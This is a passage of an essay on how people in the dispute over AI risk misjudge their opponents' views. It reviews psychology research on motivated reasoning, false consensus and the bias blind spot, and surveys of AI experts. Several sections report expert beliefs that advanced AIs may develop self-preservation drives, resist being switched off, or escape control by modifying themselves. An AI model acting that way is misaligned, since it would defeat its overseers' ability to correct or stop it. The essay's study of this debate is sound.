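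In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), the economist Michael Thaler tested for motivated reasoning about politics. Participants guessed the answer to a factual question, choosing a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying, for example, that the true answer was higher. It came at random from a source that always told the truth or from one that always lied. Because participants thought the answer was equally likely to be above or below their guess, they should have thought both sources equally likely to say "higher". The message therefore gave them no information about which source had sent it, whatever they believed beforehand. Yet people trusted messages more when they suited their party. This is fairly good evidence that political motives affect judgment, unless participants' guesses did not reflect what they really thought.

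Motivated reasoning is therefore probably real. But when someone committed to one view of AI finds the other side's evidence weak, an observer who does not know what that person believed beforehand cannot tell how much of the reaction comes from wanting their own view to be true.

### How stubborn are committed people?

In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) asked who resists evidence most. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together. Some of this team had argued that conservatives are more rigid than liberals, some that the two sides are about equally rigid, and some that extremists on both sides are the most rigid. They listed 44 measures of rigidity and discarded any that a member thought flawed, which left only how far people change their minds when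 they see evidence.

Participants rated the accuracy of a political statement from 0 to 100, read some evidence for it and then rated it again. For example, one statement was that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, and its counterpart was that state economies do better under Republican governors. Each person saw one of the two, chosen at random. The team chose sources, such as universities, that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally. The first study had 2,455 usable participants. The second had 3,726, because the team recruited extra people who described themselves as very liberal or very conservative.

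Depending on the topic, between 54% and 68% of people moved towards the evidence, and between 11% and 25% moved away from it. In the first study, liberals moved by an average of 20.4 points and conservatives by 17.7. In the second, the averages were 14.7 and 12.8. People with more extreme views moved slightly less. Across both studies combined, an increase of one standard deviation in extremity was associated with 1.0 to 1.5 points less movement on a scale from −100 to 100.

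These differences are very small. Some of them may come from the scale, since a person who already rates a statement at 95 can rise by only five points. Some participants may also have moved because they guessed that the researchers expected it. And the study did not measure motives, because an extreme liberal and a moderate differ in what they already believe as well as in what they want. But it does make less likely a popular explanation of the AI dispute, that people with strong views cannot take in evidence against them.

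The team members agreed on all the numbers but expected readers to interpret them differently. Supporters of the first theory could point out that the difference always ran in the same direction, and supporters of the second that it was close to zero. The researchers had spent months designing a fair test together but had not agreed beforehand on how large a difference would matter. Alexander, Narayanan and Kapoor had the same trouble with the word "meaningfully".

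Corrections of false claims show a similar pattern. According to Guess and Coppock, Wood and Porter ran 36 versions of a 2010 experiment on different issues and found that correcting a political falsehood strengthened belief in it in only one. The original experiment had suggested that corrections can have this effect. Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) quotes a breakdown by ideology in which liberals' beliefs moved significantly towards the facts on 85% of issues, moderates' on 96% and conservatives' on 83%, and corrections did not backfire in any group on any issue. If this holds for AI, people who have misstated a rival's view should usually accept a plain correction of a factual point. It is less clear that they would accept a correction about the rival's motives, which they cannot look up.

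### Motives in the AI dispute

People in the AI dispute often attribute their opponents' views to what those opponents stand to gain. Some of the motives in the table are common in online arguments, and the others are easy to construct.

| Motive | How it could favour the superintelligence view | How it could favour the normal-technology view |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Companies raise investment on the promise of enormous power, and safety groups raise donations on the danger | Companies face less regulation if their products seem ordinary |
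| Status | A person may be remembered as one of the first to see what was coming | A person may be admired as the sober expert who resisted the hype |
| Identity | Friends and colleagues take short timelines for granted | Friends and colleagues regard such talk as marketing |
| Fear | A frightening outcome comes to mind easily and seems likely | A reassuring account is a relief |
| The wish to matter | One's own work may decide the future of humanity | Human skill and institutions will go on shaping the future |

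Every row lists a motive for both conclusions. Someone who knew only that a forecaster cared about money or status could not tell which view she held. Since the same motive would fit the opposite view equally well, it explains little about why she holds hers.

The allegations also conflict. Critics say that AI safety researchers' jobs depend on the risk being high. Defenders reply that anyone who wanted to be rich would have picked another career, and that developers have at least as good a reason to play the risk down. People who already thought the risk high were also more likely to go into safety work, which would produce a group of worried specialists even if nobody's salary had ever influenced their beliefs. The critics face the same problem as the researchers who selected students with strong views on the death penalty, since the groups they compare differed before anyone gave them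 evidence.

People sometimes reject a view they want to be true. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues against Narayanan and Kapoor, although the critic who wrote it wishes they were right. She writes that they made some of their points "with the implicit intention of minimizing the impact of AI", while acknowledging that they deny understating it. But her own case shows that people can reach conclusions they don't want, so it is risky to infer Narayanan and Kapoor's motives from their conclusion.

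The critic tells a story about chess that shows how hard the inference is even in hindsight. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, turned down IBM's offer to split the prize money 60–40 before he played its computer Deep Blue in 1996. He won that match and lost the rematch in 1997. He had beaten 32 chess computers at once in 1985 and Deep Blue the year before the rematch, so a modest person with his record might also have expected to win. Kasparov later promoted a form of chess in which a human and a computer play as a team, and argued until at least 2017 that such teams were stronger than the best computer alone. The critic says the human had become useless by about 2013. If she is right about the date, pride explains his view after 2013 better than it explains his confidence in 1997, because by 2013 the evidence was against him.

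A motive does matter when others have to rely on someone's word. Suppose a laboratory's staff say that their unreleased system can do most AI research. Suppose also that there was a 90% chance of their saying this if it were true and a 30% chance if it were false. Their statement should then triple a listener's odds that the claim is true. If they had so much to gain that the chance was 90% either way, their statement would not be evidence either way. Their motive would make the claim less likely than it was before they spoke only if they were more likely to say it when it was false.

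Much of the argument between the two camps can be checked without trusting the speaker. Anyone can compare Alexander's point about the history of forecasting, and Narayanan and Kapoor's point about how long organisations take to change, with the historical record. A listener who dismisses either point because of the speaker's motives discards evidence for no good reason. He also finds it harder to state the argument, because he remembers the speaker's supposed motive instead of the speaker's reasons.

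Few experiments seem to have varied people's identity or party and measured how they read evidence about AI, and none seem to have randomly given forecasters a stake in one view. The quiz experiment suggests how one might work. Researchers could recruit readers with no settled opinion about AI, tell them at random that they will later have to defend or attack *AI as Normal Technology*, and then have them all read it. Before any debate, each reader would write down what the text claims and why, and the people who wrote it would mark the summaries without knowing which side each reader had been given. Researchers could repeat the experiment with *AI 2027*. If the future attackers made more mistakes than the future defenders, a motive would have caused some of the misreading. If the attackers remembered the arguments better, as the people who had failed the intelligence test did, it would be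 harder to blame misreading on what people want.

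## Experiments on how people judge those who disagree with them

People can misread an opponent without wanting to. When they guess what someone else thinks, they tend to start from what they themselves know and find obvious, then adjust for the differences they are aware of. If they adjust too little, they make mistakes that don't come from wishful thinking. Psychologists have described several such mistakes since the 1970s, mostly in students and voters. These mistakes overlap, but each would distort an opponent's view of AI somewhat differently.

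### The curse of knowledge

The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging what others know or find obvious. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber named it in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). They asked one group to estimate real companies' earnings for a past year from earlier financial records. A second group also saw the true earnings and had to predict the first group's average estimate. Its predictions tended to err towards the true earnings. If the first group's average estimate was $2 a share and the true figure was $3, for example, the second group would tend to predict more than $2. When the second group's members traded with one another in a market that rewarded accurate predictions, the error shrank by about half. They had a financial reason to predict accurately, so motivated reasoning is an unlikely explanation for the error.

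In her doctoral research at Stanford in 1990, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of famous songs on a table while a listener tried to name them. The tappers expected listeners to name about half of the songs, but listeners named only 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the melody in their heads and found it hard to imagine hearing only knocks.

Naming a tune from its rhythm is very hard, so that 2.5% is not a measure of how badly people explain their ideas. *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) reports seven experiments on a simpler task, in which people predict where someone with outdated information will look for an object. The experiments confirmed the effect, but it was much smaller than earlier research had reported.

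In the AI dispute, writers make this mistake more than readers do. Narayanan and Kapoor knew that better data lowers irreducible error, but their April passage on forecasting does not mention it. On the other side, people who fear that AI will seek power often rely on instrumental convergence. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues define this as a hypothesised tendency of intelligent agents to develop similar sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding destruction, because these help with almost any final goal. A writer who has known the argument for years may leave it out. The reader then imagines a machine with a human lust for power and finds the idea silly, and the writer thinks the reader is careless.

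People who sympathise with a view should make such mistakes too, because they can't see the missing premise either. Consistent with this, some sympathisers of the normal-technology view misread what GPT-5's release meant for it, and hostility could not have caused their mistake.

### False consensus

People who hold a view tend to estimate that it is more common than people with the opposite view estimate. This tendency is called false consensus. As *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect* points out, they need not believe they are in the majority.

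Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four stories. In one, you praise a supermarket to a man outside it, who then reveals that he has filmed you and asks you to sign a release for a television commercial. Students who would sign thought 76% of their peers would too, while those who would refuse thought 57% would sign. The researchers also asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that said "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Those who agreed thought 62% of people would agree, while those who refused thought 33% would.

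In another of their studies, 80 students answered questions about their own lives and opinions and estimated how other students would answer. The effect was strongest for political expectations. Students who expected a woman on the Supreme Court within a decade thought that 63% of students agreed with them, while the rest thought that 35% of students expected this. The researchers found no significant effect for everyday activities such as watching television. Beliefs about what AI will do in the next ten years seem more like these political expectations than like everyday activities.

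False consensus has replicated very well. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the supermarket story with 7,205 people and found a gap of 26 percentage points between signers and refusers. A story about a speeding ticket produced a gap of 24 points among 7,827 people. Both effects were larger than in 1977, although several other well-known findings shrank or vanished in the same project. Klein and colleagues also cite a 1985 meta-analysis that found a moderate average correlation of 0.31.

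Such a gap does not prove that anyone has made a mistake. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that a person's own choice is evidence about what other people would choose. Suppose someone has no idea what share of people would sign, and considers every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. If she would sign, she should estimate that two-thirds of people would. If she would not, she should estimate one-third. Two reasonable people could therefore be 33 points apart. But her own choice should count no more than anyone else's. If she also knows the choices of n other people picked at random, k of whom would sign, her estimate should be

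(k + 2)/(n + 3) if she would sign, and (k + 1)/(n + 3) if she would not.

The gap is now 1/(n + 3), which is only about 4 points once she knows the choices of 20 people.

People seem to give their own answers too much weight when estimating how many others agree with them. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, asked participants how many people would agree with each of 40 statements from a personality test. The bias persisted even among those who had learned about it, had received feedback on how many people really agreed, or both. Rieskamp and colleagues found that the format of the question can determine whether people seem to overestimate or underestimate how common their own views are.

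The formula also assumes a random sample, but people mostly hear from others like themselves. *Conservative bias, selective political exposure and truly false consensus beliefs*, a study of German opinion on asylum, found that false consensus was 0.73 standard deviations stronger among people whose sources mostly confirmed their views than among people with mixed sources. Because people choose their sources, it is hard to say how much of the difference those sources caused.

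The forecaster Peter McCluskey described a similar experience at a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, where experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of various catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) describes him as one of the superforecasters who were more concerned about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues quote McCluskey as writing that he had been spending a lot of time on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a common topic, and had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI advances were mostly hype. He was therefore "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped".

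McCluskey's remark shows how false consensus could lead to a poor answer, though it does not measure the effect, because he did not estimate how many such people there were. Someone who has forgotten that intelligent people hold a view has no reason to learn their arguments, and may reply to a cruder version. A researcher whose colleagues all regard superintelligence as marketing could be just as unprepared for a serious argument that it is close.

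People also overestimate how much their own side agrees. *A Replication of Stern, West, and Schmitt (2014) Indicates Less False Consensus* found that liberals, moderates and conservatives all did this, and that conservatives did it most. The study had 1,005 participants. A supporter of either AI camp might similarly present a personal opinion as the whole camp's position, giving opponents a misleading account to criticise.

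### Naive realism

Ross and colleagues also asked students what sort of person would make each choice. One group only imagined being asked to wear the sandwich board. In that group, students who said they would refuse made much stronger judgments about the character of someone who agreed than about someone who refused. Their scores, which were higher for more extreme and more confident judgments, averaged 170 and 109. Students who said they would agree averaged 133 for both.

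Lee Ross later put such findings into a broader theory of naive realism, the assumption that one sees the matter as it is. *Naive Realism in Everyday Life* (1996), which he wrote with Andrew Ward, explains how this assumption affects disagreements. People expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree with them. They may first assume that someone who disagrees is uninformed, and offer more information. If that fails, they conclude that the other person can't or won't reason properly, or is biased. They tend to overlook the possibility that the other person understood the situation differently from the start.

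Liberman, Samuels and Ross tested that oversight in *The Name of the Game* (2004). People who knew a group of Stanford students picked out those they thought especially likely or unlikely to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The researchers told some students that it was the "Community Game" and others that it was the "Wall Street Game". About two-thirds of the first group cooperated in the opening round, compared with about one-third of the second. The predictors had expected the name to matter much less, and the students' reputations did not predict who would cooperate. A second experiment with Israeli pilots and their instructors had similar results.

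In *Social Framing Effects* (2012), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues also found more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game". The difference vanished when players moved one after the other, which suggests that the name affected what they expected from each other more than how much they wanted to cooperate. The researchers did not test whether observers fail to anticipate the name's effect.

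A person making this mistake about AI would attribute an opponent's policy to character when it follows from the opponent's beliefs about the situation. Narayanan and Kapoor support open models because they think restricting them would concentrate power, but a supporter of the superintelligence view might see this as recklessness. A supporter of the normal-technology view might see a proposal to delay superintelligence as a bid for control, even though its supporters think going ahead could be catastrophic.

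Reactions to the 2022 tournament fit Ross and Ward's account. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not taken in the main arguments for AI risk and would have worried more if they had. Others suspected that the experts had spent too much time with people who shared their worldview. Both explanations assume that one group would have moved towards the other if it had been better informed or had mixed with a wider range of people. Either could have been true, and Rosenberg and colleagues designed a further study partly to find out.

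### The bias blind spot

In 2002, Pronin, Lin and Ross described the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in other people than in oneself. In one of their surveys, participants read about eight biases, such as taking credit for successes but blaming failures on circumstances. They rated themselves as less prone to these biases than the average American. Their ratings showed no clear difference for three personal shortcomings, including procrastination and a fear of public speaking. Pronin and colleagues argued that people can notice themselves putting off work but cannot watch their own biases operate. When they look inward, they find only what seem to be good reasons.

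FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2021 replication as "mixed", though the main claim held up. Participants again rated themselves as less biased than other people, by about one standard deviation. But they also thought they had fewer shortcomings than others, by about a third of a standard deviation. The original studies averaged about 55 participants, probably too few to detect a difference that small. Ordinary self-flattery therefore seems to explain part of the larger gap for biases.

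In the replication, 621 Americans also compared their own personalities with the average person's and then read that most people rate themselves too favourably. Only 18% said they might have done the same.

A forecaster with this blind spot who learns about motivated reasoning will find many examples in the other camp and few in her own. She may know that money, status and friendship could push people towards either view of AI, but think they explain only her opponents' beliefs. When opponents give their reasons, she treats those reasons as cover for a motive and may stop trying to remember them.

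People can recognise some of their own wishes. *AI is Not Normal Technology* acknowledges one of its author's, but that wish was easy to admit because it ran against her conclusion. It would be more impressive for a forecaster to identify a wish that supports what she already believes.

### Thinking we know them better than they know us

*You Don't Know Me, But I Know You* (Pronin, Kruger and colleagues, 2001) described an illusion of asymmetric insight, in which people think they know others better than others know them. In one study, participants filled in the missing letters in word fragments. They said their own answers revealed little about them, but they were willing to draw conclusions about a stranger from the stranger's answers. In another study, liberals and conservatives each claimed to understand the other group better than it understood them, though both claims could not be true.

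This illusion could be especially harmful to a debate because it gives people a reason to reject corrections. If a critic thinks he understands Narayanan and Kapoor better than they understand themselves, he will give little weight to their objection that he has misread them. The same applies to an opponent of *AI 2027* who thinks he knows why its authors "really" wrote it.

Evidence is mixed on the related claim that people think their own lives are less predictable than other people's. Pronin and Kugler found this effect among students in 2010. *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* describes three attempts to repeat one of their experiments, with 1,031 people in total. The effect appeared when some people judged themselves and different people judged others, but not in the test where each person judged both. Each person in the 2001 research on rival groups also compared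 both sides, so that finding particularly needs its own replication.

Sometimes one side does understand the other better. Talaifar, Buhrmester and colleagues (2020) point out that people with low status and power understand others more than others understand them, and report a similar imbalance for people with low self-esteem. A likely reason is that people with little power have to anticipate what powerful people will do. In the AI dispute, which side has less power depends on the setting. A historian of technology at a conference full of people who expect superintelligence will hear their arguments all day, while few of them may ever need to learn hers. A safety researcher in an economics department may have the opposite experience. Either could be right to feel misunderstood by people they understand fairly well.

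### Imagining that opponents are more extreme

*Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995) reports a study that asked people on both sides of the abortion debate for their own views and their estimates of other people's. Participants overestimated how far apart the two sides were. They exaggerated how extreme their own side was, as well as how extreme their opponents were. People who supported neither side also overestimated the gap, so people can make this mistake without being committed to a side.

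Researchers now often call such errors perception gaps. *The Perception Gap* (Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon, 2019) reports a survey of Americans for the organisation More in Common. Democrats and Republicans thought that about 55% of their opponents held views the survey counted as extreme, when the true figure was about 30%. Uncertain people often guess near the middle of a scale, which could account for some of the error, but this would pull guesses towards 50% and not past it.

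In *The General Fault in Our Fault Lines*, a study of 10,207 people in 26 countries, Ruggeri and colleagues (2021) asked participants how they thought a rival group would react to something the participants' own group did. People generally expected a more negative reaction than the rivals reported. This result was first found in the United States and held broadly elsewhere.

There is also some evidence that commitment makes perception gaps larger. In *Perceiving Political Polarization in the United States*, Westfall, Van Boven and colleagues (2015) used more than 30 years of election surveys and found that Americans consistently overestimated the distance between the two parties' supporters. Those who identified strongly with a party or held extreme attitudes saw the greatest distance. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about commitment would predict, but a survey can't show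 which came first. People may become more committed because they think the other side is extreme.

In the AI dispute, people who worry about superintelligence would be making this mistake if they imagined that their critics deny AI is dangerous at all, and the critics would be making it if they imagined that everyone in the other camp is nearly certain of doom. When the two teams met in July 2025, they were surprised at how little they disagreed about the near future, which suggests that they may have overestimated their disagreement beforehand. Even after correcting this, they still disagreed greatly about the following decade.

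### Does expertise help?

Knowing a subject well can make it harder to predict what others will find difficult. In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Hinds asked experts, novices and people with intermediate experience to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. The experts underestimated the time and were the worst predictors. Techniques meant to correct this helped them little. Hinds suggested that people with intermediate experience may predict best, perhaps because they know the task but still remember learning it.

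If this carries over to AI, the leading researchers in a camp may not be the best people to explain its case to outsiders. Someone who came to the argument a year ago might explain it more clearly, though she would probably know less about the difficult parts.

General intelligence does not seem to remove the bias blind spot either. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), West, Meserve and Stanovich found no sign that it was smaller in people with greater cognitive ability. Professional training may not remove it. In *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* (2017), Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues surveyed 403 forensic examiners, who analyse evidence such as fingerprints. About 71% agreed that bias was a concern in forensic science as a whole, 52% that it was a concern in their own specialty, and only 26% that it affected their own judgments. Some of the 26% may have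 been more candid than the other examiners without being more biased.

The closest parallel to AI specialists comes from a dispute among English professors in the 1990s over whether students should mainly read the traditional classics or a wider range of authors. Keltner and Robinson (1997), in *Defending the Status Quo*, asked professors on both sides which books they would choose for an introductory course and which books their opponents would choose. The two sides had more in common than either thought, even though these professors were experts in close reading who debated the subject professionally. The traditionalists, who were defending the existing curriculum, judged their opponents less accurately than the reformers did. This difference fits the idea that people with less power learn more about those with more.

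Experts can still understand each other. They usually know their subject deeply, but that is different from knowing what their opponents think about it. In the study Rosenberg and colleagues ran after the tournament, AI specialists and sceptical forecasters could summarise each other's arguments well, but they had spent weeks reading and talking to the other side.

### How far the results carry over to AI specialists

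*Many Labs 2* gives some reason to expect these effects outside the original laboratories, because its estimates of effect size varied more with the effect being studied than with the sample or setting. But Klein and colleagues did not compare students with specialists who had spent years on a question and publicly committed to an answer.

False consensus may be weaker among AI specialists when they judge their whole field, because they can look up surveys of it. It is probably stronger when they rely on conversations with colleagues. The curse of knowledge seems likely to affect them too, since it comes from knowing a great deal. Writing for the public might reduce it if editors and strangers ask what a sentence means, though writers whose readers already agree with them get fewer of these questions.

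The research on perception gaps is harder to apply to how someone reads a particular essay. In most of the studies, voters guessed the opinions of millions of strangers, so the findings are more relevant to what an AI researcher imagines "doomers" or "sceptics" believe. Alexander had Narayanan and Kapoor's text in front of him and could quote it. A mistaken idea of the typical opponent might still affect which sentences a reader notices, but the voter studies did not test that.

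If specialists make the same mistakes as students and voters, public argument should correct their mistakes about each other's claims sooner than their mistakes about each other's motives, because published claims are easier to check.

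## Surveys and text analyses of AI experts

Most of the experiments on how people misjudge opponents used students and voters. There is less research on AI specialists, and none of the studies below asked specialists to state a rival view and had people who hold that view grade the answer. The studies do show which beliefs specialists tend to hold together, which ideas they recognise and which steps of an argument they leave out.

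### Two clusters of belief

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability a person gives to a catastrophe caused by AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship during which he ran the survey. The average scores he reports for safety researchers all match multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions.

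Respondents said how far they agreed with nine statements. Field based these on objections AI experts had raised in earlier interviews after hearing the standard arguments for existential risk. The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. They also wanted to build AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted AI researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks.

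These clusters of beliefs don't show that experts form two separate camps, because the same beliefs would go together if experts were spread evenly between extreme worry and no worry. Many respondents were clearly in between, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

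The clusters also only loosely match the superintelligence and normal-technology views. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI, but they signed a statement that AI systems will remain misaligned. Someone who agrees with them could doubt that an off switch always works and still expect limits on access to be enough.

### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Field also asked how well respondents knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. About 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, but only 23% knew scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people) that well, and 21% instrumental convergence. Field writes in his abstract that 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but in his results 37% knew at least a little about it.

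People who knew these terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who weren't. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so knowing the term accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises. If he is right, some of the dispute comes from a failure to understand.

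But people may instead know few of the terms because they are unworried. Someone who thinks AGI is a century off has little reason to read about how to supervise it.

The safety researchers could also have produced much of the correlation by themselves. Their work requires them to know the vocabulary, and they were far more worried than the other respondents. Suppose their familiarity with instrumental convergence was 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else's, which is a guess. With the levels of worry Field reports, including them would produce a correlation between −0.15 and −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the other experts.

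His survey included a small experiment. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about AI or technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents became slightly more worried afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This counts a little against the idea that sceptics only need information, but the test was weak because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 for each text.

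People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Only 37% of the respondents knew even a little about the term "instrumental convergence", but about half expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, as the concept predicts.

The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning terms. A sceptic could argue from this that worry comes from ignorance of how AI works, but that argument would have the same weaknesses as the argument that scepticism comes from ignorance. Field did not ask worried experts about the literature that sceptics rely on, such as histories of how long factories took to reorganise around electric motors, and they might have done just as badly on it. A fairer test would ask each group to explain the other's main ideas, since a person can recognise a term without understanding the argument behind it.

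Some of the written comments are closer to evidence of misreading. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent described AGI becoming conscious and trying to eliminate humans, as in films. Another said people wrongly assume that those who warn of catastrophe are talking only about today's language models. Other comments show rejection without misunderstanding. One reader complained that a text extrapolated naively from a graph, and pointed out that by the same reasoning computer components would keep shrinking until they were impossibly small. Whether or not the objection is good, it addresses an argument the other side makes.

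### What speakers leave unsaid

In *Why They Disagree* (first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what experts say in interviews rather than in questionnaires. They used the Lex Fridman podcast, in which a computer scientist interviews researchers, executives and other guests, often for two or three hours. Language models summarised what guests said about the effects of AI in almost 500 episodes and broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

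The analysis produced 1,943 conclusions, and 76% of them rested on at least one implicit premise, a step the argument needs but the speaker does not state. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence, because that would require extremely complex software that never has a bug. The models added the implicit premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

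The 76% partly depends on how much the models filled in, because nearly every ordinary argument leaves something out. The differences between kinds of premise are more informative. For each kind, the table shows how often speakers left it unstated across all topics, how common it was in arguments about existential risk, and how often it was the root of a disagreement there. A root disagreement is one that would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

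| Kind of premise | Left unstated | Share of premises on existential risk | Share of root disagreements on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 32.3% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 4.9% | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past fact | 9.1% | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgment | 42.5% | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 39.7% | about 5% | about 4% |

Speakers left out about 40% of their definitions and value judgments but only 9% of their factual claims. Koçak and colleagues think speakers omit what seems obvious to them, which fits the curse of knowledge. These omissions could be a common source of misreading.

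A listener may notice that a speaker has omitted a fact and ask about it, but usually overlooks a missing definition because they already have a meaning for the word. Yampolskiy explained that he used "control" to mean a guarantee that lasts forever, but many speakers don't explain what they mean. The AI researcher Yann LeCun compared AI safety to the turbojet, which engineers made safer over decades by improving the design. Someone who thinks of control in LeCun's way and hears only that "we can't control superintelligence" may conclude that the speaker denies engineers can make AI any safer.

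When someone leaves a value judgment out of their argument, a listener can invent a motive for them. For example, someone who wants to slow AI down may think that even a small risk of extinction outweighs getting new medicines sooner. If they don't say so, a listener who weighs the two differently may decide that the speaker simply dislikes technology.

On existential risk, speakers mostly disagreed about cause and effect and about what will happen. Comparing LeCun with Yampolskiy, the models found seven disagreements, four of which depended on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The two other underlying questions were whether well-behaved AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to a disaster that allows no second chance. Neither man seemed to think extinction was acceptable, and they seemed to disagree little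 about current AI.

Only about 4% of disagreements on existential risk stemmed from definitions, which is some evidence against the idea that the two sides mainly talk past each other because they use words differently. But the models may have missed such cases. For example, LeCun said that better AI is more controllable, and Yampolskiy said that a system able to modify itself can escape any guarantee. The models classified this as a disagreement about a cause, but if the two men meant different things by "control", it was partly about the definition of that word.

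Definitions and values seemed to matter more when guests discussed whether AI companions harm human relationships, though there were too few arguments to be sure. Only about a quarter of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on that subject contradicted each other, compared with 82% on existential risk. For example, an optimist might say that a chatbot relieves loneliness while a pessimist says that human company is better, and both could be right.

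### What guests said their opponents believe

In the models' account of his interview, LeCun said that "AI doomers" expect superintelligence to arrive as a single event in which one machine suddenly takes over. Yampolskiy, in the same comparison, expects systems to keep improving and eventually to modify themselves, without any such event. LeCun's description fits Yudkowsky's 2008 argument much better, so he describes some of his opponents accurately and misreads others.

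The investor Marc Andreessen said that people who fear AI contradict themselves, because they imagine a system capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind obedience to a rule could derail it. Many of those people would probably reject this description of their view and say that a system can understand what its makers want and still pursue something else.

The models recorded these statements as factual premises, in the same category as statements about software or weapons. Koçak and colleagues did not count how often guests described their opponents' beliefs. Someone could count these descriptions in the same transcripts and ask the opponents whether each one was right, which would measure misreading much more directly. The count would also have to include what pessimists say about optimists.

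### How far to trust the extraction

Two doctoral students checked part of the work. Each extracted the arguments from the same 30 summaries by hand, then judged what the models had produced. In the first round, at least one student had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments, and both found arguments that the models had missed. After the team revised the system, both accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation and found nothing that the models had invented.

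That is a good result for the step the students checked. But they started from summaries written by the models, so they could not have noticed anything the summaries left out. They also did not check how the models sorted disagreements into causes, forecasts and facts, or which disagreements the models labeled as roots. And no speaker confirmed holding the implicit premises attributed to them. The models interpreted each speaker as trying to be coherent, which is a form of Davidson's charity and carries the same risk of misreading.

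One podcast is also a narrow source. Fridman chooses the guests, and they talk to him without having heard the opponents the models later compare them with. Koçak and colleagues note that they analysed expressed reasoning, which may differ from the private reasoning behind an opinion. A guest moved by loyalty or fear could still give a causal argument in public. Rosenberg and colleagues' forecasters also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, which gives the result some support.

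### Questions written in one side's terms

Researchers who write survey questions have to decide what is worth asking, and people with another worldview may find the questions as foreign as Narayanan and Kapoor found the request for a scenario of 2027. The best-known example is the survey run by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its 2,778 respondents in 2023 had all published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Half of them thought there was at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

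Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many were "asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, and he pointed out that not every researcher takes this for granted. He also thought the survey focused on how much to worry instead of asking for a careful analysis of risks.

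A researcher who doubts the assumption can still answer such a question, but readers may misunderstand the answer. Suppose she gives a 30% chance that anyone will ever build such machines, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do. She should answer 10% to the conditional question, although she puts the overall risk from such machines at only 3%. This problem does not affect the main extinction questions, which are about "future AI advances" and do not tell respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence.

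Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist, objected that AI Impacts had not invited authors from the main conferences on AI and ethics. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, though not to the exclusion of everything else.

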